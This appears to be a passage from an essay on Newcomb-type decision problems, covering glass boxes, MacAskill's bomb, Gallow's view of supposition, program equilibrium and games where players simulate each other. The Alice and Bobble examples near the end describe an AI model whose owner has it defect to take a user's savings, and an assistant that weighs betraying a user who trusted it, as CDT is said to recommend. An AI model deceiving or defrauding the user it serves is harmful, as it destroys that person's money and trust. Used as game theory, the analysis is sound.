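Bentham's Bulldog describes a case with the same structure as the hitchhiker's, but without a promise. Everyone in the world is asleep. A predictor simulates you and wakes you only if it expects that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. Its predictions are 99.9 percent accurate. Waking is very good for you, and if it is worth far more to you than your leg, FDT recommends cutting the leg off when the time comes. Bentham's Bulldog finds that crazy. People who would pay the driver but keep the leg may be paying out of gratitude, though losing a leg is also much worse than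 losing $1,000.

### What the theories recommend once you see the million

A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, whether both are glass or one is opaque. If one is opaque, an evidential decision theorist takes only that box, because her choice is evidence about its contents. If both are glass, she can already see the contents, so she takes both. When she sees the $1,000,000, she gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one, however accurate the staff's predictions are.

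The change leaves her worse off on average. She will take both boxes whatever she sees, so the staff usually leave the glass box empty, and at R = 0.9 she expects only $101,000. If she arranged before the scan to wear a blindfold, and the staff knew about it, she would take one box and expect $900,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $799,000 for the blindfold. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT, because a rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. A causal decision theorist would gain nothing from a blindfold, but, as with the opaque box, she would pay before the scan for a binding commitment to leave the $1,000.

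An FDT agent leaves the $1,000 even if nothing commits her to doing so, provided the staff modelled her reasoning. She considers each answer her procedure could give to the input "the box is full" and judges it by the results she would have expected before the staff made their prediction.

Value of "leave the $1,000" = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100

Value of "take both" = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

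In the second line, she mostly imagines an empty box, although she sees a full one. The first figure is $100 higher than in the ordinary problem because she can take the visible $1,000 whenever she sees that the staff have wrongly left the other box empty. Topper also notes that FDT does better with glass boxes than with an opaque one.

Schwarz agrees that almost all one-boxers leave with $1 million and most two-boxers with $1,000, but he disputes what this shows. If you compare two people who both see $1 million, the one who follows CDT leaves richer. FDT agents do better only if you also count how often each kind of agent gets a full box. Schwarz thinks that frequency could matter to an engineer deciding what sort of agent to build, but the visitor in front of the box isn't making that decision.

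He also points out that FDT sometimes evaluates an act only by scenarios in which nobody performs it. If the staff never made mistakes, someone whose procedure is to take both boxes on seeing a full one would never see a full one. FDT would then reject taking both boxes when the box is full because of what happens when it is empty.

### MacAskill's bomb

In the laboratory, ignoring what you see costs $1,000. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a case where it would kill you. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to see which you would take. She put the bomb in Left if she expected you to take Right, and left both boxes empty if she expected you to take Left. She made one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions.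 She left a note saying that she expected you to take Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

CDT and EDT recommend paying $100 to take Right. FDT recommends Left, because if your decision procedure output Left, the simulation would almost certainly have chosen Left too, and there would be no bomb. MacAskill objects that taking Left violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the act with the best outcome for you if you are certain what the world is like and what each act would bring you.

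This story leaves unclear whether the simulated chooser saw a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* removes the doubt by making the boxes transparent and the prediction about what you do when you see a bomb in Left.

Defenders of FDT accept the recommendation to take Left. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that someone who would take Left almost never faces a bomb and otherwise pays nothing, while someone who would take Right loses $100 nearly every time. It also quotes a commenter, Vaniver, who compares MacAskill's objection to calling airline passengers morons because their plane crashed. *The Omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 1*, a post from an exchange between two bloggers, adds that Left is the better choice unless you value your life at more than $100 trillion trillion. The post also argues that you make the decision at two points, only one of which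 is in your head.

The comparison works for someone choosing a disposition before the prediction is made. But you can already see the bomb, whereas passengers board without knowing that their plane will crash. A passenger who could pay $100 to step safely off a falling plane should do so, however good the odds were at take-off.

A commenter on the *Defense* gives a more radical reply. An algorithm has a definite response to every possible observation, so a predictor can work out what you would do on seeing a full glass box even if you never see one. On this view, seeing the full box doesn't prove that the situation is real, because your decision may prevent it from ever happening. Another commenter finds this incoherent, arguing that anything happening to you must be real.

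The second commenter seems right about a prediction that somebody works out on paper, because nobody in the calculation sees anything. But to learn from a full simulation how you respond to a full glass box, the staff would have to show one to the simulated person, and you might be that person. If you are, leaving the $1,000 gains the original at least $999,000, whereas if you are the original, it costs you $1,000. A causal decision theorist who cares equally about the original's money should therefore leave the $1,000, even when she can see the million, if she thinks the chance that she is the simulation is above 1 in 1,000. With the bomb, the same reasoning favours Right unless she is almost certain that she is the simulation, because choosing Left could save the original $100 but would kill her if she is the original.

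Bomb also requires extraordinary trust in the predictor. Suppose you value your life at $10 million and think the bomb might have been there whatever your procedure recommended. Even if you weigh the outcomes as FDT does, you should take Right if that chance exceeds 1 in 100,000. MacAskill can stipulate certainty because he is targeting the principle behind FDT. But his example gives little guidance about what FDT would recommend to a real person who found a bomb in the box.

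### Choosing and supposing

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that CDT, EDT and FDT all require you to maximise expected utility but differ on how to imagine the results of an act. If they are right, the glass-box case may be a test of a theory of supposition, that is, a theory of what to change and what to hold fixed when you suppose that you act in a certain way.

In *Decision and foreknowledge* (2022), Gallow uses this distinction to defend CDT in cases where an oracle reports the future. Suppose a bet costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and the oracle tells you it will land tails. If you suppose that you bet, and give the coin its usual even chance, the bet seems to be worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25. CDT then appears to recommend a bet you know you will lose. Gallow keeps CDT but rejects the use of even chances in this supposition. Betting has no influence on the coin, so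 you should hold the result fixed at tails, which makes the bet worth −$50.

In the laboratory, your choice doesn't influence the contents of the glass box, so under the same rule you should hold them fixed and take both boxes. With the bomb, you should take Right. Neither case involves foreknowledge in Gallow's sense, which is knowledge caused by the future event itself. The box is full because of the staff's earlier prediction, not your later choice.

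Gallow also considers an oracle who says that you will take $1 when you could have $100. You should take the $100 anyway, and as you do, you will stop knowing that you were going to take the $1. Similarly, a full box is evidence that you will leave the $1,000, but that is no reason to leave it. If you take both, you show that the staff were wrong.

Gallow recommends that people tempted to treat evidence as control look at the choice as a better-informed onlooker would. If the boxes are glass, you already have the onlooker's information, so the friend who helped prepare them and always signalled "take both" can't tell you anything new.

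A functional decision theorist rejects Gallow's rule because she lets the box's contents vary with the output of her procedure. She also uses evidence differently from CDT and EDT, which start from what you believe after seeing the box. In FDT, the observation only determines which output you are considering, and you then weigh the outcomes as though you hadn't looked. You could accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about shared functions and still think you should use all your evidence, in which case you would take both boxes.

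The glass-box and bomb cases therefore involve more than a theory of supposition. You also have to decide whether to choose the act that is best given what you have learned or follow the rule that was best before you learned it. Gallow's work shows that a causal decision theorist can answer consistently, but it doesn't refute someone who prefers to follow the rule.

### What visibility changes in the checklist

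Seeing what is in the box changes only what you know. You still can't influence the large prize, and you can still change your mind. Neal rules out knowing the prediction, and knowing it would also break his condition that your estimate of its accuracy stay fixed. Once you see a full box, you know that the staff are right if you take only that box and wrong if you take both. Those accuracies of 1 and 0 average 0.5, just below the threshold of 0.5005. EDT and CDT then agree, so this is not a Newcomb problem on Bermúdez's stricter definition. Only FDT's advice still depends on how the staff made their prediction.

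When visitors can see what is in the boxes, the prediction can also influence their choice, so a good record may not show that the staff can read anybody. Suppose the staff follow the shorter rule and simply predict one box or both. If every visitor takes one box on seeing a million and both on seeing an empty box, the staff could toss a coin to decide whether to put in the million and still be right every time.

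The longer rule prevents this, but it makes accuracy harder to measure. The staff never find out what people with empty boxes would have done with full ones, just as the driver never learns whether the travellers she left behind would have paid. To check, somebody would have to record the staff's predictions, fill the box for everyone without telling the visitors, and see who left the $1,000.

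## When the reader is a player and both sides can read each other

The laboratory staff follow a fixed rule, so what they do depends only on what they read in you. But a reader might have its own aims, and you might be able to read it too. These cases are easiest to study with computer programs, because anyone who has a program's source code can inspect it or run it.

### Submitting a program

Suppose you write a program to choose between the boxes for you, and a member of staff reads it before deciding whether to fill the opaque box. If her predictions are 90% accurate, a one-boxing program is worth $900,000 and a two-boxing program $101,000 under both CDT and EDT, because the program you submit causes her prediction. A causal decision theorist therefore submits a one-boxing program.

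The two theories would still agree if your program faced many pairs of boxes, some filled by the reader and others at random, and received a signal identifying which kind each pair was. Under both theories, you should submit a program that takes one box when the reader filled the pair and both boxes when the pair was filled at random.

This leaves Newcomb's problem unsettled, because the program you submit may itself have to decide which boxes to take. A two-line program doesn't weigh anything, so it's fair to say that you made the real decision before the scan and nothing is left to decide when the program runs. But you could also submit a program that receives a description of its situation, compares the options and picks the better one. By the time it runs, the opaque box is already full or empty, and the old dispute about which option is better returns. A program that follows CDT will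 take both boxes, and the staff, having read it, will probably have left the opaque one empty.

So a causal decision theorist wouldn't submit a program that follows CDT, just as she would have paid before a scan to bind herself to one box. The choice of a procedure affects what is in the box, but a choice made while the procedure is running doesn't. People can therefore agree on which procedure to choose and still disagree about what to choose once it is running.

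The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld draws a similar distinction in an interview, *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan 2026). One can ask what code a person outside the game should submit, or what a program should do when others are predicting it. He finds the first question less philosophical, and he doesn't think anyone has fully worked out how the two are related.

### Programs that compare texts

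Consider again the two visitors in separate rooms, each of whom can take $1,000 and gets $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves the thousand. This time each visitor submits a program, and each program receives the text of the other. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, shows that both can do well by submitting this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, leave the $1,000. Otherwise, take it.*

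The texts match, so both programs leave the thousand and each visitor gets $1,000,000. A visitor who submitted any other program would get at most $1,000, because the other visitor's program would take the thousand. Neither visitor can gain by changing her program alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Tennenholtz calls a Nash equilibrium between submitted programs a program equilibrium. Without the programs, the only Nash equilibrium is for both visitors to take the thousand.

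Lewis would take the thousand even against his perfect twin, but he could submit this program without changing his views. The other program takes his program's text as input, so his choice of what to submit can cause it to cooperate.

Many other outcomes are possible. Tennenholtz proves that a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs the players could reach by some combination of strategies, provided each player gets at least the amount the others could hold her to by punishing her. In this game, that amount is $1,000. One visitor's program could therefore leave the thousand only 60 percent of the time while the other's always leaves it. The first visitor would expect $1,000,400 and the second $600,000, but the second would do worse by changing her program, since any change would set off the punishment. Oesterheld has mixed feelings about such results because they also allow many bad outcomes.

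Comparing texts is also fragile, because an extra space in one program makes both visitors lose the million. A sturdier program searches for a proof that the other program will leave its thousand, leaves its own if it finds one, and otherwise takes it. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, lets two such programs cooperate without an endless series of proofs about each other's proofs. The theorem is that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself.

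If the statement "both programs leave the thousand" were provable, each program would find the proof and leave its thousand, so the statement would be true. The proof system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement itself. Each program therefore finds a proof and leaves its thousand. This works even if the programs search only for proofs up to a certain length, as long as the limit is high enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) verified this limited version with the proof checker Lean in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

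People can't exchange source code, and a brain scan would probably reveal only part of how someone decides. Duclaux and colleagues also model such partial knowledge. Each program receives a probability distribution over the programs the opponent might have submitted. If the distribution always assigns all its probability to the opponent's actual program, the players are fully transparent. If the distribution is the same whatever the opponent submits, it provides no information about the opponent, and submitting a program amounts to choosing an act in the original game. In their experiments with prisoner's dilemmas, equilibria could sustain more cooperation when transparency was greater.

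Proofs are hard to find for large, messy programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) instead uses language models to interpret an opponent's code approximately. Language models have also written the programs themselves. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they produced programs that parse the opponent's code and adapt their strategy to it.

### Programs that run each other

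A program could also run its opponent and copy what it does. Suppose both visitors submit the instruction "run the other program against this one, then do the same". The first program runs the second, which runs the first, which runs the second again, and so on, so none of these runs produces an answer.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids the loop by adding a step at the start:

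1. With a small probability ε, leave the $1,000 without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and do the same.

Every run now has a chance of stopping, so the chain ends with probability 1. It contains (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, or 99 if ε is 0.01. The last program in the chain leaves its thousand, the one above it copies that choice, and so on up to the real program.

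If you submit a program that leaves the thousand with probability *p*, Oesterheld's program leaves its own with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*. Your expected payoff is therefore

[ε + (1 − ε)*p*] × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000

With ε at 0.01, always taking the thousand earns you $11,000 and always leaving it earns you $1,000,000. Leaving it is better for any ε below 0.999. The limit is lower when cooperation is worth less. It is 2/3 in a game Oesterheld describes in the interview, where each player either keeps $1 or gives the other $3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) gives the same limit and proves that these programs also cooperate with programs that search for proofs.

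Oesterheld's program gives up its $1,000 even when the opponent would have cooperated regardless. The method also fails with three players if each program simulates both of the others, because each run then starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average, and for small ε the number of simulations keeps growing. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by having each program control the random numbers that its simulations receive, so that every simulated program stops sooner than the one that runs it. If all the programs share a source of random numbers, this recovers nearly all of Tennenholtz's outcomes. Without a shared source, no method based only on simulation can recover them all.

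In another arrangement, described in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), a device shows both players the same simulation of their own game before they choose. If the simulated players have no such device, the real players know they are real as soon as they see the simulation, and both defect. If the simulated players also have the device, as do the players in their simulation and so on, nobody who sees a simulation can tell whether she is real. The device occasionally does not run another simulation, which keeps the series finite.

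Suppose both players leave the thousand unless they have seen somebody take it. Taking it gains you $1,000 if you are real. If you are simulated, the players watching you will take theirs in response, which costs the real player $999,000. If the device runs a further simulation with probability *s*, that is also the probability that you are simulated. Leaving the thousand is then at least as good when

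*s* × $999,000 ≥ (1 − *s*) × $1,000

which holds whenever *s* is at least 0.001. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the whole arrangement is equivalent to playing the game repeatedly with an uncertain end. They point out that this kind of cooperation doesn't depend on accepting one-boxing, because the reason to cooperate is that the other player may see what you do. Cooperating with a twin who can't see you generally does depend on it.

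### Paying to simulate another player

The laboratory staff scan every visitor and pay according to their rule, whatever it costs them. If they cared only about money and could keep any they didn't put in the box, they would leave the box empty regardless of the scan. Parfit's driver has a better reason to read people, because she gets $1,000 from those who pay. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, note that work on Newcomb's problem usually treats the predictor's behaviour as fixed. In their own games, the reader decides whether a prediction is worth buying.

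In the main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If she trusts the assistant and it cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If she trusts it and Bobble has instructed it to defect, Bobble takes her savings and the profit, $150,000 in all. Without simulation, Alice expects that she would lose her money by trusting the assistant, so she walks away. Bobble then shares some of the assistant's code, which lets her pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the assistant and find out what it will do.

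Alice can't simulate Bobble every time in equilibrium. If she did, Bobble would always cooperate, and she could save $7,000 by trusting it blindly instead. But if she always trusted it, Bobble would defect. There is an equilibrium in which Bobble defects 7 percent of the time and Alice simulates it with probability 5/6 and trusts it blindly the rest of the time.

Alice's gain from trusting blindly = 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250

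Alice's gain from simulating = 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000 = $16,250

Bobble's gain from defecting = 1/6 × $150,000 = $25,000

Bobble also gains $25,000 by cooperating, so neither side has a reason to change. Both do better than if Alice had walked away, though walking away is also an equilibrium. Lowering the cost of the simulation makes Bobble defect less often without making Alice simulate more often. If it cost only $1,000, Bobble would defect 1 percent of the time, and Alice would still simulate with probability 5/6, because that keeps Bobble indifferent.

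Kovařík and colleagues prove that easy simulation can benefit both players in a broad class of games where lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation. In some other games, it harms both. In one of their examples, two founders could profit from a joint business, and one of them would then protect her share with a password. If the other founder could easily simulate her choice of password, he would steal the money. She would expect this and refuse to start the business.

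The results also depend on how much a simulation reveals. In the 2023 paper, Alice learns exactly what the assistant will do. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024), she learns only how likely a robot is to cooperate or defect. She gains $20,000 if it cooperates and loses $100,000 if it defects. The robot's owner, Bob, can lower the chance of cooperation to about 83 percent before she would rather walk away. At that point trusting the robot gains her nothing on average, so she can't recover the cost of simulating it, and trust collapses again. Simulation becomes useful if Alice can also trust the robot partially, with less to gain and less to lose. Bob then has to keep the chance of cooperation at about 88 percent, because below that she would switch to partial trust.

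A program submitted to the laboratory could exploit the same weakness. Suppose the staff know only the program's probabilities and fill the box whenever the program is more likely than not to take one box. A program that one-boxes 51 percent of the time would then always get the million and would earn $1,000,490 on average. Nozick's rule of leaving the box empty for anyone who randomizes prevents this.

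### Perfect prediction equilibrium

Program equilibrium keeps the usual definition of equilibrium and changes what the players submit, whereas *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) changes the definition. In the games it considers, players move in turn, see all earlier moves and are never indifferent between outcomes. Each player assumes that the others have foreseen her move and would have foreseen a different one if she had made it. Every player knows that they all reason this way.

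In one of their examples, Peter can either walk away, which leaves him and Mary with 0 each, or trust her. If he trusts her, she can either cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or cheat, which gives her 2 and him −1. In standard game theory, you work backwards from the last move. Mary would cheat if Peter trusted her, so he walks away.

Under perfect prediction, Mary reasons that if she were going to cheat, Peter would have foreseen it and walked away. Cheating after he has trusted her is therefore impossible, so she cooperates, and Peter, who foresees this, trusts her. Fourny and colleagues prove that every game of this type has exactly one such equilibrium, and that no other outcome is better for all the players. Program games, by contrast, usually have many equilibria, some of them unfair.

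Mary is in the same position as Parfit's hitchhiker after reaching the city, because she already knows that Peter has trusted her. The theory therefore requires more of her than EDT does. A causal decision theorist would say that Mary gains 1 by cheating once it is her turn, and that doing so would just prove Peter wrong. The theory assumes this cannot happen, so it doesn't cover a player whose opponent is right only nine times in ten.

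Fourny and colleagues regard one-boxers and two-boxers as equally rational people who disagree about whether the prediction would have been different if the choice had been, so they don't claim that everyone must accept the assumption. They also say that this kind of dependence is technically statistical. But smoking and the lesion are statistically dependent too, and few people think Susan should give up cigarettes. Her case falls outside the theory only because the theory deals with players who predict one another, so it doesn't explain why a prediction should count when a lesion doesn't.

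### When you can simulate the predictor

Suppose the staff feed your scan into a fairly simple prediction program, and you have copies of both along with a much faster computer. You can run their program and find out what they predicted. You then know as much as you would if the box were glass, so CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes.

The staff's program can't simulate you in full, because you would be simulating it in turn and neither simulation would finish. It can still predict your choice, because anyone who finds out what is in the box and then takes whatever pays most will take both boxes, whether the box is full or empty. The program predicts two-boxing, the staff leave the box empty, and you calculate that it is empty and collect $1,000. An evidential decision theorist without a computer would have taken one box and probably got the million.

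Being able to simulate the predictor therefore needn't make you harder to predict. You could make every prediction about you false by calculating it and doing the opposite, but then you would leave with nothing whenever the box was empty.

In a more formal version, the predictor searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that you will take one box, and fills the opaque box only if it finds one. If your choice depends on first simulating that whole search, a proof about you may well exceed the length limit, and the box stays empty. If you settle on one box by a short general argument, without waiting for the simulation, the predictor can find a proof, so the extra computing power hurts you only if you let your choice depend on the simulation's result.

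It is unclear whether this means you should ignore the result. A participant in the discussion of *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* notes that the agent in these formal models doesn't know that the predictor's proof system is consistent, and that two-boxing is arguably right for such an agent. The participant still finds it worrying that the agent can prove it would get nothing by one-boxing, but can't prove that it would get the million. A two-boxer could add that if the predictor will predict two-boxing whatever this agent concludes, the prediction doesn't depend on the agent's decision.

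A bargaining game shows the same disadvantage without any boxes. In *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a human and an agent that can fully simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the amount they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. If the agent makes the best reply to the number it foresees, the human should write 9, because the agent will then write 1. An agent known to write 5 regardless would get 5. Kovařík and colleagues also describe a game in which having the option to simulate can leave the simulator worse off, even though using it is free and voluntary.

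### Which of these are Newcomb problems

Most of these games fail the independence question on the checklist, because what one player submits affects what the other does.

| Who is choosing | Newcomb problem? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer whose program the staff will read | No | Her program influences what they put in the box |
| A reasoning program that runs after the staff have read it | Yes, if it doesn't know what they predicted | Its choice comes too late to affect the box |
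| A player whose program another program will read or run | No | Her program influences the other player's act |
| Bobble, when it instructs the assistant | No | The instructions determine what Alice's simulation shows |
| Mary, once Peter has trusted her | No | She already knows what he did |
| A visitor who has run the staff's prediction program | No | She already knows what is in the box |

A reader with aims of its own can still create a Newcomb problem. Suppose Alice always inspects the assistant's code without running it, and trusts the assistant only if she expects it to cooperate. The assistant then works out for itself what would earn Bobble the most, without knowing whether she trusted it. Defecting earns Bobble $125,000 more if she did and makes no difference if she didn't, so CDT recommends defecting. EDT recommends cooperating if Alice's inspections are reliable enough, because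 cooperation is good evidence that she trusted the assistant. The assistant therefore faces a Newcomb problem when it acts, even though Bobble's earlier decision about how to build it was an ordinary strategic one.
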